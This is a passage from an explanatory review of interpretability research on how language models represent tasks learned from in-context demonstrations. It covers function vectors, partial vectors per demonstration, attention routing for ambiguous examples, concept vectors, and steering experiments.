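To find out what the links carry, the researchers replaced the links' contents with states from other prompts. Aggregation worked just as well with states from different but correct demonstrations, so the later layers use the task rather than the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "France, London" made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy, apparently because identifying the inputs as athletes and the outputs as sports is enough.

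The links between demonstrations mainly carry this kind of general information. When the task was to name capital cities, replacing earlier countries with other countries did not hurt performance. Replacing them with random words did, and the model then often copied a word instead of naming a capital.

Links through the earlier separators mattered little on these tasks. Cutting them all lowered accuracy on the capital-cities task from 0.88 to 0.85. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that copying the states at such tokens restores almost no performance.

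### One partial vector per demonstration

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the aggregation stage in six models from the Gemma-2 and Llama 3 families, computing a separate function vector for each prompt. Unless another model is named, their figures below come from Gemma-2 2B, where they used 20 heads.

To isolate one demonstration, they applied a mask that lets the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. The function vector under this mask is the demonstration's partial vector, $v_i$. The running example gives two of them, one from a run in which the final colon can attend to "big : grand" and "hot", and one from a run in which it can attend to "early : tôt" and "hot". Wang and colleagues then looked for weights that rebuild the full vector:

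$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each position has one weight, shared by all the prompts in a batch. The rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real vector that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875.

Some of this is built into attention. Consider a single head, and ignore the query for simplicity. Let $Z_i$ be the sum of its exponentiated attention scores on demonstration $i$, and $m_i$ its output when it can attend only to that demonstration. If the mask changes nothing else, the head's full output is exactly

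$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Z_i}{Z_1 + \dots + Z_n}\, m_i$$

But these weights depend on the prompt and differ between heads. The mask can also change the last token's query vector and therefore the attention scores. The experiment shows that a fixed set of weights still works well across many prompts and for all the heads together.

Much of the high similarity comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild each function vector from the partial vectors of a different prompt for the same task, the mean cosine was still often 0.80–0.85, and $R^2$ was often 0.70–0.80. Only the gap between these scores and those from the original prompt's own partial vectors depends on the particular demonstrations. Scrambling the dimensions of the partial vectors reduced the similarity almost to zero.

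To test whether the rebuilt vector also makes the model perform the task, Wang and colleagues added it to prompts without demonstrations and compared its best accuracy, over a range of layers and strengths, with that of the real vector. With three or five demonstrations, it recovered most of the real vector's effect. With 20 demonstrations, on two tasks in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the mean cosine fell to between 0.85 and 0.92, while the rebuilt vector's accuracy was 0.82 to 1.12 times that of the real one. A weighted sum can therefore differ somewhat in direction from the real vector and still keep most of its effect.

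Dong and colleagues had proposed such a weighted sum based on their theory of simplified transformers, and these results support it in ordinary language models. But the partial vectors are not fully independent. By the time the last token attends to "early : tôt", the representation of that pair may already include information from "big : grand". Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with attention between demonstrations blocked. A weighted sum still fitted well, but the weights changed.

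### Ambiguous demonstrations

Contextualisation matters most when some demonstrations fit more than one task. In "menu : menu, early : tôt, hot :", the first pair fits both copying and translation into French, because "menu" is also a French word, while the second fits only translation.

Suppose a partial vector has just two numbers, one for translation and one for copying. The ambiguous pair gives $(1, 1)$ and the unambiguous pair gives $(3, 0)$. With equal attention, the total is

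$$0.5\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(3, 0) = (2, 0.5)$$

Now raise the attention score of the second pair by 1.39. Since $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, it receives four times as much attention as the first, and the total becomes

$$0.2\,(1, 1) + 0.8\,(3, 0) = (2.6, 0.2)$$

Translation now outweighs copying by 13 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, even though neither partial vector has changed.

Real models shift attention toward unambiguous demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built five tasks in which about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. One was a past-tense task with verbs such as "let", whose present and past forms are identical. In this task's ten-demonstration prompts, three pairs were unambiguous, so an even split would have given them 30% of the attention that the function-vector heads paid to demonstrations. They received 61% in the intact model and 32% when the demonstrations could not exchange information.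 Nearly all of the preference for unambiguous pairs therefore came from this exchange, called contextualisation.

On ordinary tasks, contextualisation instead spreads attention more evenly across the demonstrations, whereas without it the heads attend more to later ones. In ten-demonstration prompts for capital cities, contextualisation moves the average position of attention from 5.98 to 5.44.

The fitted weights shift as well. For past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, they were:

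| Demonstration | 1, ambiguous | 2, unambiguous | 3, ambiguous | 4, unambiguous | 5, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange between demonstrations | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The last demonstration had the largest weight when the demonstrations were separate and almost none in the intact model.

Even without contextualisation, the heads paid some extra attention to unambiguous pairs in five-demonstration prompts. To test whether the keys caused this, Wang and colleagues held the last token's query vector fixed and gave the ambiguous pairs keys from unambiguous pairs in other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. Giving the unambiguous pairs keys from ambiguous pairs had a similar effect. The keys must therefore encode some difference between the two kinds of pair before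 the demonstrations exchange any information.

That difference could be simple. In four of the five tasks, ambiguous pairs are those whose output is identical to the input, so the heads may just respond more to pairs whose output differs from the input. The fifth task, English to Japanese, is a better test because its ambiguous pairs have outputs that are also correct in Chinese, although the heads could still be relying on the writing system.

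### Routing and content

Contextualisation could help by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to or what they take from them. Bakalova and colleagues tested the combined effect on past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous. Gemma-2 2B scored 95% when intact but 56% when the demonstrations were kept separate. With them separate, most of its errors were copies of the query. Linking neighbouring demonstrations raised the score only to 68%. Reaching 89.9% required a larger set of links, including some through separators.

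Within this larger set, they replaced the keys and values that the last token receives from some of the demonstrations. Accuracy stayed at 90% when the ambiguous pairs' keys and values came from prompts with only ambiguous pairs. These keys and values therefore don't need to include information from the other pairs that the task is the past tense. But accuracy fell to 46% when the unambiguous pairs' keys and values came from prompts with only unambiguous pairs, so these apparently do need to reflect the presence of ambiguous pairs.

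Replacing keys and values together can't show which of them matters. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a two-by-two experiment. They took the queries and keys, which determine the routing, either from the intact model or from a run without exchange between demonstrations. They made the same choice for the values, which determine the content. Let $F(r, c)$ be the accuracy that the resulting function vector restores, with $r = 1$ for intact routing and $c = 1$ for intact content. Each part's contribution is its average gain over both settings of the other:

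$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\right]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\right]$$

For example, suppose accuracy is 0.40 with neither routing nor content intact, 0.60 with only routing intact, 0.44 with only content intact, and 0.70 with both intact. Routing then contributes $(0.20 + 0.26)/2 = 0.23$ and content contributes $(0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07$, which add up to the full gain of 0.30.

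Wang and colleagues calculated these contributions for every combination of model, task and number of demonstrations, using two arrangements of each ambiguous prompt. The table shows the number of cases in which each part contributed at least 0.05.

| Contribution of at least 0.05 | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 93 | 25 |
| Content only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
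| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

On ambiguous tasks, routing clearly contributed in 146 of 180 cases and content in 56. On ordinary tasks, more than half the cases showed no clear gain from either. The balance also depends on the model. In Gemma-2 9B, both parts contributed in 20 of 30 ambiguous cases, compared with 3 of 30 in Gemma-2 27B.

Routing probably helps more consistently because it directly reduces the share that goes to pairs that also support the wrong task. Changes to content are less selective. With intact routing, adding intact content moved the average function vector closer to the averages for both fully ambiguous and fully unambiguous prompts, though usually more towards the unambiguous average. The change in content sometimes lowered accuracy.

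Routing also depends on the last token's query vector. When Wang and colleagues took this vector from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations, attention on most ambiguous tasks moved from the unambiguous pairs to the ambiguous ones. When they changed only the query word, the heads mainly attended less to the demonstrations overall. But the query vector doesn't have to encode the exact task. Vectors from prompts that reversed each pair, or repeated the input as the output, often worked about as well as the originals.

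Bakalova and colleagues found no sign on their five ordinary tasks that a demonstration counts for more when its input resembles the query. This differs from the simplest theories of in-context learning, which assume such matching. Replacing the keys or queries used in aggregation with those from other prompts for the same task changed accuracy by at most four percentage points.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple alternative theory based on a one-layer model that must choose between two tasks. In an optimal solution, unambiguous demonstrations of the two tasks produce opposite vectors, $u$ and $-u$, and an ambiguous one can produce the zero vector. Giving an ambiguous demonstration a share $s$ of the attention would then weaken the signal from $u$ to $(1-s)u$, so the best share is zero whenever an unambiguous demonstration is present. Real models are far from this optimum, since ambiguous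 pairs still received 39% of the attention in the past-tense prompts.

### Features that detect and execute a task

Sparse autoencoders are another way to study this process. They are networks trained to express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used them in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* to study Gemma 1 2B on prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".

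They found two kinds of feature. Task-detection features become active where a task has just been completed, and about 97% of their activation in these prompts falls on the demonstrated outputs, such as "cold". Task-execution features become active just before a task is to be completed, and about 90% of their activation falls on the arrows. In ordinary text, an execution feature for antonyms is active at "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears.

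Kharlapenko and colleagues identified the execution features by decomposing task vectors with an algorithm that keeps a feature only if it helps the model perform the task. Across several models, the algorithm removed 50–80% of the active features with little or no loss in the task vectors' effect. Most of the remaining features affected one task or a few related ones, such as translations into English.

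The detection features worked best at layer 11 and the execution features at layer 12. When the researchers removed a task's main detection feature, its main execution feature usually became much less active. They held the attention weights fixed, so the effect must have come from a change in the content that attention moved. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into gerunds.

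This account is consistent with the aggregation stage, in which information moves from the demonstrated outputs to the last separator. It can't show contextualisation, because Kharlapenko and colleagues pooled all the outputs in a prompt into one group and all the arrows into another. It is also incomplete, because circuits of 500 features recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average.

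### Several tasks at once

If partial vectors add up, demonstrations of different tasks should produce a mixture. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) reported evidence for this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, before the work on partial vectors. They gave Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 prompts containing 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set, the model had to add two numbers and give the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11.

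The models did not weight the tasks equally, even though each task had the same number of demonstrations. But in all four sets of tasks, every model gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. A model does not need training on mixed prompts to do this. When half the demonstrations supported one answer and half supported another, a small GPT-2-style model trained only on single-task prompts gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

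In Llama-3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at places that roughly matched the proportions of the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences in other dimensions, so they also inserted blends of two task vectors directly:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda) v_2$$

The blends made the model give probability to both answers, as real mixed prompts do, but they also produced more irrelevant output, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. After writing the first token of an answer, the model usually continues with only one of the tasks.

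### Beyond word pairs

The weighted sum and the advantage of routing over content have been shown only for tasks that turn one word or name into another, with at most 20 demonstrations. The evidence for the two-stage account of language models comes from the same kind of task. Bakalova and colleagues also found some support for contextualisation in small transformers they trained on linear regression. With few layers, these transformers predicted much less accurately when their demonstrations were separate, and adding links between the outputs restored most or all of the lost accuracy.

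A single word pair can often identify its task, so it makes sense that each pair yields a useful partial vector. But for rules that take several demonstrations to define, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, found no single task vector that could replace the demonstrations. Information about the rule formed separately at each demonstrated answer, and all these positions contributed to the output.

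Wrong demonstrations are also a different problem from ambiguous ones. The plain-language summary of *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* suggests that unclear or misleading examples may have less influence than expected, but the experiments tested only unclear ones. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested misleading examples on two tasks that models can't do without demonstrations: working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, and learning the meanings of invented words. They changed one demonstration to follow a different rule and left the rest correct.

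Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, this one change lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven correct demonstrations surrounded the wrong one. In 81% of the arithmetic problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong only after the change, it had used the wrong demonstration's operation. Probes found both the correct rule and the wrong demonstration's rule in the early and middle layers, and disabling a few attention heads improved performance by over 10%. A preference for unambiguous demonstrations may not help here, because a wrong demonstration can indicate its rule as clearly as the correct ones do.

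## What the task representation contains

An inserted vector that makes a model answer "hot" with "chaud" could encode the relation between the words, the target language, the layout of the list, or a mixture of these. Most of the vectors described so far came from prompts with the same layout as the prompts that received them, so these possibilities are hard to tell apart. Separating them requires changing one factor at a time and checking which one the output follows.

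### The relation and the format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the relation fixed and changed the format. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tense, plurals, categories ("apple" to "fruit") and causes ("rain" to "wet"). Each relation appeared as English word pairs, French word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

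They then ranked each model's attention heads in two ways. One ranking used the average indirect effect, the measure behind ordinary function vectors, computed over all three formats. The other ignored the model's output and asked whether a head's own output stays similar when the relation stays the same. Let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between a head's outputs on prompts $i$ and $k$, and let $d_{ik}$ be 1 if the two prompts share a relation, in whatever format, and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two over all pairs of prompts:

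$$\text{RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\left(\{s_{ik}\}, \{d_{ik}\}\right)$$

Given an antonym list, a multiple-choice antonym question and a plural list, a head scores high if its outputs are similar for the two antonym prompts and different for the plural list. It scores low if its outputs are similar for the two lists, because they then reflect the layout.

Adding up the outputs of the top heads from the first ranking gives a function vector, and doing the same with the second ranking gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same relation in a word list and in a multiple-choice question were almost at right angles. The function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters, so letter answers don't fully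 explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, with some trace of format. This is partly a result of the method, because the second ranking selects heads whose outputs group by relation.

The two rankings have different heads at the top. The table shows how many heads they share in their top 3, 5, 10 and so on. The last column gives the average overlap between two random lists of 100 heads, which is $100^2$ divided by the number of heads in the model.

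| Model | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The strongest heads on one list are almost never the strongest on the other, although both kinds of head lie in similar layers. The separation is only partial, since the top 100 heads on each list overlap about three to seven times as much as random lists would.

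Steering gives a more independent test, because the second ranking did not use the output. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French pairs, then a query such as "salty". Without an edit, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to "sa", the start of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors extracted from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

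| Format the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French antonyms of "salty", so the function vector from French prompts carried both the antonym relation and a push towards French. The French in the steering prompt can't explain this by itself, because the vector from English pairs produced "sweet" in the same prompt. The multiple-choice function vector mostly carried the punctuation that opens an answer.

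The effect of function vectors from French prompts may be only partly specific to French. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts did. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language, and that the prompt then determines which language.

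Overall, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, but they often lost it when the formats differed, especially if they came from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less across formats. With concept vectors, the prompt still determined the output language. When the prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, antonym concept vectors extracted from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" for "vivo".

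However, concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows but not to introduce one. If the prompt were only "hot :", adding a concept vector for antonyms would probably not make the model answer "cold". The size of all these effects also depends on tuning, since Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, the strengths that worked best on antonyms.

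A further experiment suggests that function vectors are not entirely tied to one format. Opiełka and colleagues patched single heads from intact prompts in one format into prompts in another format whose demonstrations no longer showed the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching the best head from French word pairs into English word pairs raised the right answer's probability by 0.41. The gain was 0.23 from multiple choice to English word pairs, but only 0.02 in the reverse direction. None of the top five concept heads was among the five most effective heads in any direction. Later layers can therefore use a head's output from a multiple-choice question to complete a word list, even though the function vectors from the two formats point in almost unrelated directions. This means that low cosine similarity between two vectors does not show that they have different effects.

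It is unclear what the concept heads normally do. Opiełka and colleagues raise two possibilities but test neither. The heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, much like the detection and execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found in Gemma 1 2B, or they might be a backup that the model rarely needs.

### The output language and the meaning

To translate "hot" into "chaud", the model needs the target language and the meaning of the word. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, found that copying the last token's state from one prompt into another at the right layer can transfer the target language without the meaning. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt for translating "book" from German into Italian and another for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese, each with five demonstrations. They then copied the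 last token's state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12–16 | "Limone", which is "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Libro", which is "book" in Italian |

The contents of a swapped state depend on the layer as well as the prompt. The middle row shows that the state at the last token specifies the output language before it contains the meaning of the word. A swap at layers 12–16 therefore replaces Chinese with Italian, while later layers still get "lemon" from the prompt. A few layers later, the same swap also replaces "lemon" with "book".

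This order doesn't show whether the model represents a meaning separately from its language, since it could still represent "lemon" in French and "lemon" in German as two different things. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one word across several languages and inserted the average where the word to be translated stood. If each language had its own representation, the average should have been useless. Instead, Llama 2 7B translated the average better than it translated the word from a single language. The order in which language and meaning appear may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues note that other researchers found the reverse when models recalled facts.

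### The answer and its label words

In a classification task, the model must work out an answer and express it in the labels that the demonstrations use. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tested whether these are separate steps. In their main task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts labelled the two answers "true" and "false", and others used unrelated words, such as "cat" and "dog".

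Suppose that the sentence does follow in a "true"/"false" prompt, so the model answers "true". In a "cat"/"dog" prompt with different sentences, it doesn't follow, and the model answers "dog". Tao and colleagues copied the last token's state from the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time. The output depends on how far the first run had got:

| What the copied state contains | Predicted output |
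|---|---|
| No answer that later layers can use | "dog" |
| The answer, but not yet its label | "cat" |
| The label word itself | "true" |

"Cat" is the informative result because it combines the answer from one prompt with the labels of the other, and neither prompt would produce it alone. If the model computed its answer differently for each set of labels, the later layers should not be able to make this combination.

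In Gemma-7B, all three outputs appeared in the predicted order. After swaps at layers 1–17, the model mostly still answered "dog". At layers 18–20, it gave the combined answer at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels, and at layers 21–27 "true" gradually replaced the combined answer. With "cat" and "dog" as labels on the same dataset, the combined answer appeared at layers 15–19 in Mistral-7B, 24–29 in Gemma-2-27B and 34–52 in Llama-3.1-70B.

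Tests on sorting news stories into four topics also suggested that the middle layers contain a meaning rather than a label. Some swaps in those layers made the model write "science" or "technology" for "sci/tech", or "politics" for "world", though neither prompt used these words as labels.

But the copied state might contain only the two sentences, with the later layers computing the answer from them. Tao and colleagues tested this by giving the source prompt a different task on the same kind of sentences, such as deciding whether they came from government files or fiction. Both prompts now used "true" and "false", and the receiving prompt still asked whether one sentence followed from the other. If the later layers computed the answer, it should match the receiving prompt's task. Instead, in all but one setting, the model gave the source task's answer well above the 50% expected by chance,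 even before the layers where label words take over. This control is more convincing for Llama-3.1-70B, which was 78–99% accurate on the four substitute tasks, than for Gemma-7B, which was only 58–71% accurate.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads behind a similar division, between recognising which words are labels and choosing the right one. Let $u_y$ be the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score label $y$, and let $\Pi$ keep only the part of a head's output $a$ that lies in the space spanned by all the label vectors. With $y^*$ as the right label, the two scores are

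$$\text{recognition} = \|\Pi a\|, \qquad \text{choice} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\|\Pi a\|}$$

For example, let "positive" have the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and "negative" the vector $(0, 1, 0)$, with "positive" correct. A head with output $(2, 2, 1)$ has a recognition score of 2.83 but a choice score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output $(1, -1, 3)$ has a recognition score of only 1.41, but its choice score is also 1.41 because it favours the correct label.

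In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average near the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for choice. This makes sense because an induction head copies labels from the demonstrations whether or not they fit the query. Both scores measure only the label words a head writes directly, so they could miss a head that carries an answer before it has a label. The middle-layer swaps in Gemma-7B appear to transfer answers in this form.

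### The kind of task and the particular pairings

Demonstrations can also teach arbitrary facts. A prompt that pairs "Tim" with "basketball" shows that names go with sports, and it also shows which sport goes with Tim. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, calls the first kind of information the task schema and the second binding, and argues that models handle them by separate mechanisms. The evidence comes from two patching experiments:

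| | Schema experiment | Binding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | Names paired with foods | "Tim" paired with "basketball" |
| Receiving prompt | Names paired with sports | "Tim" paired with "tennis" |
| What the patch replaces | A perceptron's output in a late layer | The whole residual stream after layer 22 of 24 |
| What counts as success | The total probability of food words rises | "Basketball" becomes the most likely word |
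| Success rate | 100% | 62% |

Both patches apply to the last token. The layer number in the binding experiment is for OPT-1.3B.

Kim also used a normalised patch effect, based on probabilities, to measure how much of the demonstrations' usual effect survives a perceptron patch. Averaged over eight models, patches from another prompt of the same kind preserved 113.8% of the effect, while patches from a different kind of task preserved 0.9%, which indicates that the late perceptrons' outputs differ between kinds of task.

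The comparison between 100% and 62% is much harder to interpret, because the two experiments differ in almost every way, including how strict their success criteria are. The schema patch would count as shifting the output towards food if food words rose from 2% to 15%, even if a sport remained the most likely answer, whereas the binding patch succeeds only if one exact word is the most likely answer.

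The schema measure also can't rule out binding. If the source run is about to answer "pizza", its late perceptrons may already be raising the probability of "pizza", which is one of the food words that Kim counts. The patch could then transfer only that answer but still be counted as transferring the general task. A late perceptron could also raise the probability of food words without representing any relation between names and foods.

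The binding patch also does not isolate binding. The residual stream includes the outputs of all earlier perceptrons, so replacing the whole stream should transfer the schema as well. The experiment cannot detect this transfer because both prompts pair names with sports. Kim calls the result a double dissociation, which would require one edit that changes the kind of task but not the pairings, and another that changes the pairings but not the kind of task. To show this, Kim would need to apply both edits to the same prompts and measure both outcomes for each edit, but Kim reports only one outcome per edit.

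The 62% is also surprisingly low for a swap so close to the end of the model, where the copied state should nearly determine the answer. Some of the failures may be mistakes the source run would have made anyway, since ordinary accuracy averaged 72% across Kim's tasks and models.

Another of Kim's experiments gives better evidence that late perceptron outputs carry task information. It measured the probability of the correct answer rather than of any word of the right kind. In Llama-2-7B, adding such an output from prompts that pair animals with their sounds raised this probability from 0.32% to 68.5%. Adding a random vector of the same length raised it to 2.4%, and adding a control vector built from another task raised it to 0.5%.

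Kim's explanation of why binding fails rests on only 24 test cases, in which OPT-1.3B made 11 errors. Eight of the errors copied the output of a different demonstration, and none matched what the model would have answered without demonstrations. Kim concludes that the problem is misdirected attention rather than competition from prior knowledge. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of prior knowledge. In one place, the success rate is 83.3% for answers the model already favours and 41.7% for those it doesn't, and in another the figures are reversed.

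### Properties that vary by degree

Relations, languages and labels are distinct alternatives, but some of what a context conveys is a matter of degree. English speakers can write "gave the ball to the child" or "gave the child the ball", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, edited this preference, called verb bias, in Llama-2-13B. They measured it as the share of probability that the model gives to the version with "to":

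$$R = \frac{p(\text{"to" version})}{p(\text{"to" version}) + p(\text{other version})}$$

People and language models both tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just encountered, an effect called structural priming. Zhou and colleagues first reproduced it with vectors. They gave the model several sentences with the same verb and structure, saved the state at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged these states over ten prompts. They then added the average to the state at the verb of a new sentence with no context. From layer 15 onwards, vectors from "to" sentences raised $R$ for all 22 verbs tested, and vectors from the other structure lowered it.

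To find a direction for verb bias, they collected 2,200 of these vectors and labelled each with the bias $b$ of the verb in its context. They reduced the vectors to the 50 directions along which they varied most, rescaled each coordinate to have the same spread, and fitted a regression that predicts the bias from the coordinates $z$:

$$g(\hat{b}) = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot z$$

The function $g$ stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that no edit can ask for an impossible bias. To set the bias to a chosen value $b^*$, they made the smallest change that gives the regression that value:

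$$\Delta z = \frac{g(b^*) - (\beta_0 + \beta \cdot z)}{\|\beta_S\|^2}\, \beta_S$$

Here $\beta_S$ contains the coefficients of the coordinates that the edit may change, usually the five largest. Finally, they converted the result back into a full vector and added it to the model as before.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (1, 0.5)$. The regression gives $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. If $g$ is the log-odds, the bias is 0.73. Flipping the bias to 0.27 requires a value of $-1$, so the change is $-2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-1.2, -1.6)$. The new coordinates are $(-0.2, -1.1)$, and the regression now gives $-0.12 - 0.88 = -1$.

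Zhou and colleagues compared the original vectors with three edited versions. With the original vectors, verbs that favour "to" pushed the next sentence further towards "to", so a plot of $R$ against verb bias sloped upwards. The line sloped downwards when they changed each verb's bias from $b$ to $1 - b$, and was almost flat when they set every verb's bias to 0 or every verb's bias to 1. A general disturbance of the model is unlikely to reverse the order of the verbs in one case and erase it in the others.

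The effect of sentence structure remained after the edits. Vectors from "to" sentences still gave higher values of $R$ than vectors from the other structure, whatever the bias. The state at the verb therefore carries at least two kinds of information that researchers can change separately.

The data contain only 22 different values of verb bias, so the regression might fit individual verbs rather than a general scale. Zhou and colleagues checked this by fitting it on 21 verbs and predicting the bias of the remaining one. The predicted and true biases had a rank correlation of about 0.8 at around layer 10, but the correlation was weak in layers 0–7. The edits already worked at layer 5, where the weak correlation suggests that the direction may depend more on the particular verbs.

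When people read real sentences, or language models read them in a prompt, an unexpected combination of verb and structure primes more strongly. For example, a "to" sentence has a stronger effect if its verb is usually used without "to". The unedited vectors showed the opposite pattern, because the effect of the verb's usual structure was added to the effect of the sentence's structure.

The model does seem to represent the information needed for the missing effect. Zhou and colleagues defined a surprise value as $b - s$, where $b$ is the verb's bias and $s$ is 1 for a "to" sentence and 0 for the other structure. A verb with a bias of 0.9 gives $-0.1$ in a "to" sentence and 0.9 in the other structure. From layer 15 onwards, editing this value shifted the model's preferences roughly as a surprise-driven account predicts. However, the value largely reflects which structure the sentences had,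 so the effect of editing it is harder to interpret than the effect of editing verb bias. Zhou and colleagues also took their vectors only at the verb, and the states at later words, such as the end of a priming sentence, may contain more of what drives the stronger effect.

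## Changing the prompt compared with adding a vector

In the running example, a written instruction such as "Translate into French" or a suitable vector can replace the demonstrations. Like the vector, the instruction works by changing hidden states. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) defines the instruction's effect at each later token as the hidden state with the instruction minus the hidden state without it. This difference varies with the rest of the prompt and the text the model has already written, whereas a steering vector is usually the same for every prompt. A vector can therefore only approximate an instruction. Demonstrations, instructions and vectors might still act through the same internal representation of the task.

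### Instructions and demonstrations

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this by extracting function vectors from instructions. They showed Llama 3.1 405B examples of about 50 simple tasks and had it write instructions for each, such as "Provide the capital city for the given country". For each smaller model and task, they then applied Todd and colleagues' method to prompts with the five instructions that worked best.

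An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of text as uninformative prompts, all with roughly the same length and probability as the instruction: meaningless strings of tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The choice of text made little difference to which heads ranked highest. They combined 20 heads into each vector and added it at a fixed layer.

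In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on a bare query from below 20% to above 50%. The instructions themselves did much better, as these averages without any vector show:

| Model | Query alone | Five best instructions | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 15% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 11% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13% | 77% | 82% |
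| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 85% | 85% |

The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven heads in common in each version of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in each version of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is small but unlikely to be chance. The top demonstration heads also had average causal effects 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the top instruction heads, which suggests that more heads contribute when the task comes from an instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) likewise found that most heads were regularly part of the attention paths it traced from instructions.

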